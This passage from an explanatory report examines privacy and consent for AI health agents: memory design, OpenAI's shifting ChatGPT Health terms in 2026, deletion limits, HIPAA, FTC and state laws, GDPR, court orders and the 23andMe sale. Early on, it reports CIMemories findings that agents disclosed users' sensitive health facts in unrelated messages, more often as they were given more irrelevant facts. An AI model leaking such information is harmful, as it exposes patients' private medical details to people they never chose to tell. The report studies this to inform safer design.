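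If a patient discusses her fertility treatment in a project with project-only memory, the agent can't mention it when it writes to her landlord from another conversation. CIMemories measured this kind of disclosure, and project-only memory prevents it more reliably than asking the agent to be discreet, because the model isn't given the information in that conversation. The company can still see the information, and so can anyone who opens the project on her phone.

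The boundary also cuts off useful information. OpenAI moved away from a separate health space after it found that most of its users' health conversations took place elsewhere. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, which tests whether grouping memories reduces their unintended use, notes that many memories make sense only next to others. For example, "He was diagnosed in May" becomes useless or misleading if the note that explains who "he" is is stored in another group.

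### What the agent loses when it remembers less

Li and colleagues give the clearest estimate of how much memory helps. They based 20 simulated users on real hospital records and had each talk to an agent every day for 90 days. The users often relied on something they had mentioned up to 25 days earlier. A language model scored each day from 0 to 1 for recall, accuracy, response to dangerous readings, respect for privacy and general usefulness. HealthJev averaged 0.668, compared with 0.510 for an agent without memory.

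Remembering more did not always raise the score, though. One of the three other memory systems in the test scored 0.502, slightly below the agent with no memory. Which information an agent selects and how it retrieves it seem to matter as much as how much it keeps. The scores combine privacy with usefulness, and no real patient took part, so they don't show how much privacy a patient would lose for a given gain in usefulness.

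CIMemories suggests that forgetting some facts can protect a person without making an agent's messages worse. When Mireshghallah and colleagues gave GPT-5 more and more facts that were inappropriate for the task, violations rose steadily while completeness stayed the same. But a fact that is irrelevant today may matter next year, so it is hard to decide what to forget and when. *PersistBench* (2026) raises this question in its subtitle, "When Should Long-Term Memories Be Forgotten by LLMs?"

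Different layers of data could have different time limits. The woman with the 6.2% result needs her two earlier HbA1c values, which may be years old, and the date she started prednisone, but not a record of every heartbeat from those years. The agent could delete raw readings after a month, keep monthly averages for longer, and ask her before saving a sensitive inference. Deleting everything after 90 days would protect her better against a future thief, but the agent would then have only one blood result and couldn't tell that it had risen.

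## What has the patient agreed to, and what does the law protect?

When a patient in the United States connects her records to a consumer health agent, most of what the company may do with them depends on its own terms, which it can change. OpenAI changed the terms for its health product at least twice in 2026, so a user who signed up in January had agreed to terms quite different from those that applied in late November.

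### OpenAI's terms at three dates

In January, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) described a separate space for health conversations, with its own memories. These conversations could draw on a user's ordinary chats, for example to account for a recent move, but health information would "never flow back" into those chats. OpenAI did not train its foundation models (the general models behind its products) on conversations in the space. If a user raised a health question elsewhere, ChatGPT would suggest moving it into the space for the extra protection.

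The July launch removed the separation. Connected data could now inform any chat, and memories from health conversations could personalise other conversations. OpenAI had presented the separate space as a protection in January, but now called moving to it "an unnecessary step". It still promised not to train on connected data or on conversations that used them, whatever training setting the user had chosen for ChatGPT. Chats from the earlier version stayed in a closed-off project, where their memories remained separate.

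OpenAI still made the same promise on its help page at the start of November. Under the 19 November version of its *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), OpenAI still doesn't train on the data that users sync from clinics, Apple Health or Health Connect, or use those data to target ads. But it may now use conversations that refer to the data, and content derived from them, to improve its models, depending on the user's settings.

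| | January | July | From 19 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where connected data can be used | Separate health space | Any chat | Any chat |
| Where health memories can be used | Separate health space | Any chat | Any chat |
| Training on synced data | No | No | No |
| Training on chats that use the data | No | No, whatever the setting | Yes, unless the user has turned training off |

According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on by default for personal accounts on the Free, Plus and Pro plans. A user who has never opened the data controls menu therefore allows OpenAI to train on her health conversations.

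OpenAI says the change is meant to make ChatGPT a more capable health assistant, and it could well do so. In the British study by Bean and colleagues, the human participants acted out written scenarios and often left out important details, and a language model playing the patient was a poor substitute for them. Real conversations would give a model examples of how people describe their own symptoms.

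However, excluding synced data from training protects less than it seems to, because conversations can repeat that data. If the woman with an HbA1c of 6.2% asks about her result, ChatGPT's answer would probably mention the number, her two earlier results and the prednisone. OpenAI could not train on the laboratory report, but it could train on the conversation. The exclusion mainly protects information that never comes up in a chat, such as years of heart rate readings. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* promises steps to reduce the personal information in training data, but not to remove all of it.

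Turning off the training setting protects only new conversations. Even then, OpenAI may train on a whole conversation if the user rates an answer in it with a thumbs up or thumbs down. A patient who gives a thumbs up to an answer about her blood test could therefore make the whole discussion available for training.

It is unclear how existing users learned of the November change. OpenAI commits to posting a dated new version of the notice, and says it "may" also email or notify users about material changes. It does not appear to have said what it sent this time. The notice also leaves open whether OpenAI can train on conversations users had before 19 November, when the July promise applied.

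### What happens when a patient withdraws

Suppose the woman with the 6.2% result disconnects her clinic on 1 December. OpenAI deletes the data it synced from the clinic within 30 days, but her information may also be in other places.

| What OpenAI holds | After she disconnects | What else she can do |
|---|---|---|
| Results and prescriptions synced from her clinic | Deleted by 31 December | Nothing more needed |
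| The chat that explained her result | Stays | Delete the chat |
| A memory that she dreads another daily tablet | Stays | Delete the memory and the chat it came from |
| A summary for her doctor, saved as a file | Stays | Delete the file |
| Anything a model has learned from the chat | Stays | Nothing |

When the patient deletes a chat, it disappears from her account immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* lists exceptions for chats the company must keep for security or legal reasons and chats it has already de-identified and separated from her account. Deleting a chat may not delete ChatGPT's memory of it, and OpenAI may keep logs of a deleted memory for up to 30 days.

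Other companies may also hold copies. The January version of the product used a partner called b.well to fetch records from US clinics. According to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Health?*, disconnecting the records also deleted b.well's copy, but it did not remove information from the user's chats or memories.

The item in the last row of the table is the hardest to undo. A model stores what it learns as small changes to a very large set of numbers, and the only dependable way to remove one person's contribution is to retrain the model without it. In most cases, a single conversation probably leaves little that anyone could recover, but the risk of recovery is greater for unusual details.

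The patient can therefore withdraw her consent to future data sharing fairly easily, but to delete what she has already shared, she has to search through her chats, memories and files. The company could make this much easier. When she disconnects her clinic, the agent could list every chat, memory and file that used the clinic's data and offer to delete them together.

### Can a patient consent to uses nobody has planned?

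Consent works reasonably well for an operation, because the surgeon describes it, the patient agrees or refuses, and then it ends. But a company can find a new use for stored health data years later, and a better model may infer things from old heart rate readings that nobody could have inferred when the patient agreed to share them. A careful user who read OpenAI's terms in January could not have weighed the risks of training on her health chats, because OpenAI had ruled it out.

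Most users don't read the terms. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to sign up for a fictitious social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and those who opened it typically spent about a minute on it. Nearly all of them missed a clause that required them to give up their first-born child as payment. The students had little at stake, and a patient might take more care with her medical records, but she would probably still miss a change to one sentence of the terms.

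Medical researchers have faced the problem of unknown uses for decades and have developed several kinds of consent:

- **Broad consent:** The participant agrees once to a general purpose, such as health research. UK Biobank, which stores samples and records from half a million people, works this way.
- **Purpose-by-purpose consent:** She gives a separate answer for each use, such as personal advice, model training or advertising.
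- **Renewed consent:** Her permission expires after a set time unless she gives it again.
- **Dynamic consent:** She has an online account where she can see how researchers use her data, change her choices and respond to requests for new uses.

Broad consent is the easiest kind for everyone, but in research a committee usually reviews each proposed use, so participants agree to trust the committee as well as the purpose. Someone who accepts a health agent's terms also agrees to future decisions she can't foresee, but those decisions are made by the company that benefits from them.

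How much the stricter kinds of consent bother people, which is the usual objection to them, depends on what triggers a request. If an agent used a patient's records ten times a day and asked each time, she would get 3,650 requests a year and would soon approve them without reading. If it asked only when the purpose or the recipient changed, a user who joined in January would have had two requests by the end of November, a small burden for decisions of this size. OpenAI would have asked in July whether her records could inform any chat, and in November whether it could train on those chats.

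The default answer matters at least as much as the number of questions. Suppose nine in ten users never change a setting. If training is on by default, the company can use conversations from at least 90% of users, and if it is off, from at most 10%. The users' opinions are the same in both cases, so a high participation rate when training is on by default is weak evidence of what they want.

If a company asks for permission to train on conversations, the people who agree may be younger, healthier or more trusting than those who don't, and a model trained mainly on their conversations could work less well for everyone else. The company could reduce this problem by paying a representative group of volunteers or explaining more clearly what the training is for. OpenAI lets users turn training off without losing access to Health, so those who know about the setting have a real choice.

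Even a perfect consent process wouldn't fully protect a patient. If she needs help tonight, she may agree to almost anything, and she can't judge the risk from a company that doesn't yet exist but might one day buy her data. In such cases, a rule that forbids certain uses of her data, whatever she agreed to, protects her better than another request for consent would.

### People who never agreed

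A patient's records also contain information about other people. OpenAI invites users to add their family history, so the woman might enter that her mother had breast cancer at 44. Her mother hasn't agreed to this and may not know about it. Doctors have long asked for family histories without getting the relatives' consent, and a strict requirement to get it would deprive patients of useful advice.

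A better compromise would be to let the agent use information about a relative's illness only for the patient's own care, not for training. US law already limits some of the possible harm. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 treats family medical history as genetic information and generally bars health insurers and employers from using it against someone. But the act doesn't cover life, disability or long-term care insurance.

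Children raise a different problem, because someone else often consents for them. OpenAI launched Health for adults in July, but by November its help page explained how parents could turn it off for a linked teen account. When a parent does so, OpenAI deletes the synced data but keeps the teenager's existing chats. A parent may also control whether those chats are used to train models. Neither rule lets the teenager choose again at 18, and by then OpenAI may already have trained a model on what he wrote about his depression at 15. Parental control can also conflict with medical confidentiality, since many US states let minors consent to some kinds of care, such as treatment for sexually transmitted infections, without telling their parents.

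People who gave valid consent can later lose the capacity to agree to new terms. A man with early Alzheimer's disease might understand the terms in January but not a change to them in November. If silence counts as acceptance, the people least able to object will accept the most changes. The company could keep him on the old terms until he, or someone he had chosen in advance, agreed to the new ones. HIPAA (the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act) requires a hospital to deal with a patient's legal representative much as it would with the patient. ChatGPT's connection to medical records has no similar role for a representative, such as his daughter.

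### When a record leaves the hospital

After the woman connects her clinic to ChatGPT, her 6.2% result is stored in two places under different rules. HIPAA covers the clinic's copy. It applies to healthcare providers, insurers and claims clearinghouses, and to their "business associates", the contractors that handle patients' data for them.

HIPAA also gives her the right to a copy of her record, which she can have sent to an app. Federal rules against "information blocking" generally prevent the clinic or its software supplier from refusing to send it because they distrust the app's privacy policy, although they may warn her. Once the app has the record, HIPAA no longer covers that copy unless the app works on behalf of the clinic or another organization HIPAA covers. The clinic isn't responsible for what the app does with the record.

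An agent such as Emmie, which works inside a hospital's portal, would therefore normally fall under HIPAA, while a consumer product with the same record would not. Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) reported in January that OpenAI does not describe ChatGPT Health as HIPAA compliant. The company doesn't sign business associate agreements for it and directs hospitals and doctors to two other versions of ChatGPT.

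HIPAA would add some protection, but probably less than many patients assume. A hospital needs a patient's written authorisation to sell her record or use it for most marketing, but not to use it for treatment, payment or "health care operations", a broad category that includes quality improvement. It can also share de-identified data freely, although people can sometimes be identified from it. If the hospital breaks these rules, the patient can't sue under HIPAA and can only complain to the government.

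### What the FTC can do

The FTC polices most consumer health apps. Its Health Breach Notification Rule applies to electronic health records outside HIPAA that can draw information from several sources and are managed by a company mainly for the individual. A personal health agent that combines a clinic's records with readings from a watch closely fits this description. After a breach, the company must tell affected users within 60 days. If the breach affects 500 or more users, the company must tell the FTC at the same time.

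Under this rule, the FTC treats it as a breach when a company discloses health information without the user's authorisation, even if no hacker is involved. Its first case under the rule, filed in February 2023, was against GoodRx, a company that offers discounts on prescription drugs. GoodRx had promised users that it would never share their health information with advertisers, but the FTC alleged that it had sent details of their medications and conditions to Facebook, Google and others. In 2019, for example, GoodRx allegedly compiled lists of users who had bought certain drugs, such as blood pressure medication, and uploaded their email addresses and phone numbers to Facebook so that it could show them health ads.

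GoodRx paid a $1.5 million penalty without admitting wrongdoing and accepted a ban on sharing health data for advertising. The FTC counted more than 55 million people who had visited or used GoodRx's service since 2017. The ban probably mattered more than the penalty, which came to less than three cents per person.

The breach rule would not obviously apply to OpenAI's November change, because a company that trains its own model on a conversation hasn't disclosed it to anyone else. The FTC's general power over unfair and deceptive practices is more relevant. In 2023, the FTC brought a case against the genetic testing company 1Health, formerly Vitagene, alleging, among other things, that it had broadened its data-sharing policy and applied the change to people whose data it already held, without notifying them or getting their consent. OpenAI could face a similar complaint if it trained on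 conversations from the period when the July promise was in force. A case would be harder to make if it used only later conversations, because the notice disclosed the change.

### State laws and a federal bill

Washington State has gone much further with its My Health My Data Act, most of which took effect in March 2024. It covers consumer health data outside HIPAA, including health information that a company infers, such as a guess that a customer is pregnant based on her wine deliveries and questions about fish. A company needs the consumer's consent to collect or use such data unless they are necessary for a product or service she has asked for. It needs separate consent to share the data and a signed authorisation, valid for one year, to sell them.

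The act also requires a company to get consent before it uses health data for a new purpose. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent, so a training setting that is on by default may not meet this requirement. OpenAI acknowledges in its notice that some of the information in Health may fall under the Washington law and a similar one in Nevada. It could argue that improving the model is part of providing the service, or that users can refuse at any time. But explaining a user's blood test doesn't require training on it, and being able to refuse isn't the same as agreeing.

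Washington residents can themselves sue companies that violate the state's health data law, while Nevada leaves enforcement to the state. A patient's protection can therefore change when she moves, even if her agent, her records and the terms she accepted stay the same.

A federal bill would reduce these differences. Senator Bill Cassidy introduced the Health Information Privacy Reform Act, S. 3097, in November 2025, and the Senate's health committee approved it 22 to 0 on 30 July 2026. It still had to pass the full Senate and the House. The bill would extend privacy, security and breach rules similar to HIPAA's to companies that HIPAA doesn't cover, including the makers of health apps and wearables. Published summaries differ on what notice companies would have to give users and on what the bill would require of AI, so those provisions are a poor basis for predicting its effect.

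The unanimous vote suggests bipartisan support for the general idea. But rules modelled on HIPAA might not have stopped the November change. If regulators treated improving a model as an ordinary business operation, as HIPAA treats quality improvement, a company might not have to ask patients for consent. That would depend on how the bill and the rules under it define the purposes that need no consent.

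### How Europe differs

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects health information wherever it is held, including after a record moves from a hospital to an app. A company may not process health data unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. For a consumer health agent, the obvious exception is explicit consent to a specific purpose. The user must be able to withdraw consent as easily as she gave it. She can then usually have the data erased, but withdrawal doesn't make the earlier use unlawful.

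The EU's highest court ruled in 2019 that a pre-ticked box isn't valid consent. A training setting on by default would therefore be very hard to defend as consent to the use of health data. A company can sometimes process ordinary personal data without consent if it has a "legitimate interest", but that alone isn't enough for health data. The largest fines are €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

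European patients have this protection but less choice. In January, OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT Health in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, and its successor was available only in the US at the end of November. Privacy law seems likely to be part of the reason, although OpenAI doesn't cite it in its announcements.

The European Health Data Space, a regulation that came into force in March 2025, relies much less on consent. Its first part gives patients immediate, free electronic access to their main health records and lets them see who has viewed those records. This will start with patient summaries and prescriptions in March 2029, and laboratory results and scans will follow in 2031. The second part covers the reuse of health data, including some data from wellness apps, for purposes such as research and training algorithms. This reuse doesn't require patients' consent,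 though they can opt out.

Other safeguards take the place of individual consent. A researcher or company has to apply to a public body for a permit, state a purpose, and analyse the data in a secure environment without taking out personal data. The law forbids some purposes, such as advertising and decisions to refuse insurance. This system handles unknown future uses better than consent signed in advance, because the public body can judge each use when somebody proposes it. It works less well for a patient who would allow cancer research but not commercial AI training, since the opt-out doesn't have to distinguish between them. It also depends on public bodies having enough staff and expertise to refuse bad applications, and most of it has yet to start.

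### When a court wants the data

A court can override both the patient's wishes and the company's promises. The New York Times is suing OpenAI over the use of its articles. In 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to keep consumers' ChatGPT conversations for the case, including deleted ones. The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its promise to erase deleted chats within 30 days.

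The obligation to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. But OpenAI said that October that it was still storing some data from April to September, which only a small legal and security team could open. A user with no connection to the case who deleted a chat in June, for example about a miscarriage, could not assume that it was gone. In January 2026, a federal judge upheld an order for OpenAI to give the newspaper's lawyers a sample of 20 million de-identified chats, most of them from people with no part in the dispute.

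Police can also obtain conversations with a warrant, and OpenAI's notice for Health allows it to disclose data to meet its legal obligations. HIPAA would not block this, since it also lets hospitals comply with court orders. A patient may have more protection when she talks to a professional. Since 1996, federal courts have recognised a privilege that generally keeps conversations with psychotherapists out of evidence, and many states protect conversations with doctors. No such privilege is established for conversations with a health agent, even if the patient tells it the same things.

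Short retention periods and processing on the patient's own device are the most reliable protection in a legal dispute, because a company can't hand over data it doesn't have. These measures have to be in place before the dispute begins, since a company can't delete data to protect its users once a court has ordered it to preserve them.

### When the company fails

A company that goes bankrupt may also sell the patient data it holds. The genetic testing company 23andMe had about 15 million customers when it filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. Their genetic data were among its most valuable assets, and its privacy policy allowed it to transfer them in a bankruptcy sale. More than two dozen states sued to stop the company from selling the data without each customer's consent. By June, about 1.9 million customers had asked it to delete their data.

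The drug company Regeneron first agreed to pay $256 million for 23andMe. TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, then won with a bid of $305 million, or roughly $20 per customer. The court approved the sale in June 2025. TTAM promised to keep the existing privacy policy and to let customers delete their data. Customers therefore kept most of what they had agreed to, but partly because states applied pressure and the buyer was willing to make those promises.

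US bankruptcy law gives some protection when a company has promised not to transfer customers' personal information. Any sale of that information must be consistent with the promise, or the court must appoint a privacy ombudsman and approve the sale after a hearing. Customers have much less protection if the company's policy already permits a transfer. OpenAI says it doesn't sell users' personal data, but its health notice allows it to disclose the data "in connection with a business transaction". Such clauses are common, and few patients would think of them while the company is doing well.

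A health agent's company could promise in advance to give a buyer only the records of patients who agreed to the transfer, and to delete the rest. This promise would make the company worth less to a buyer, so creditors would probably resist it unless it was already in the terms when patients signed up.
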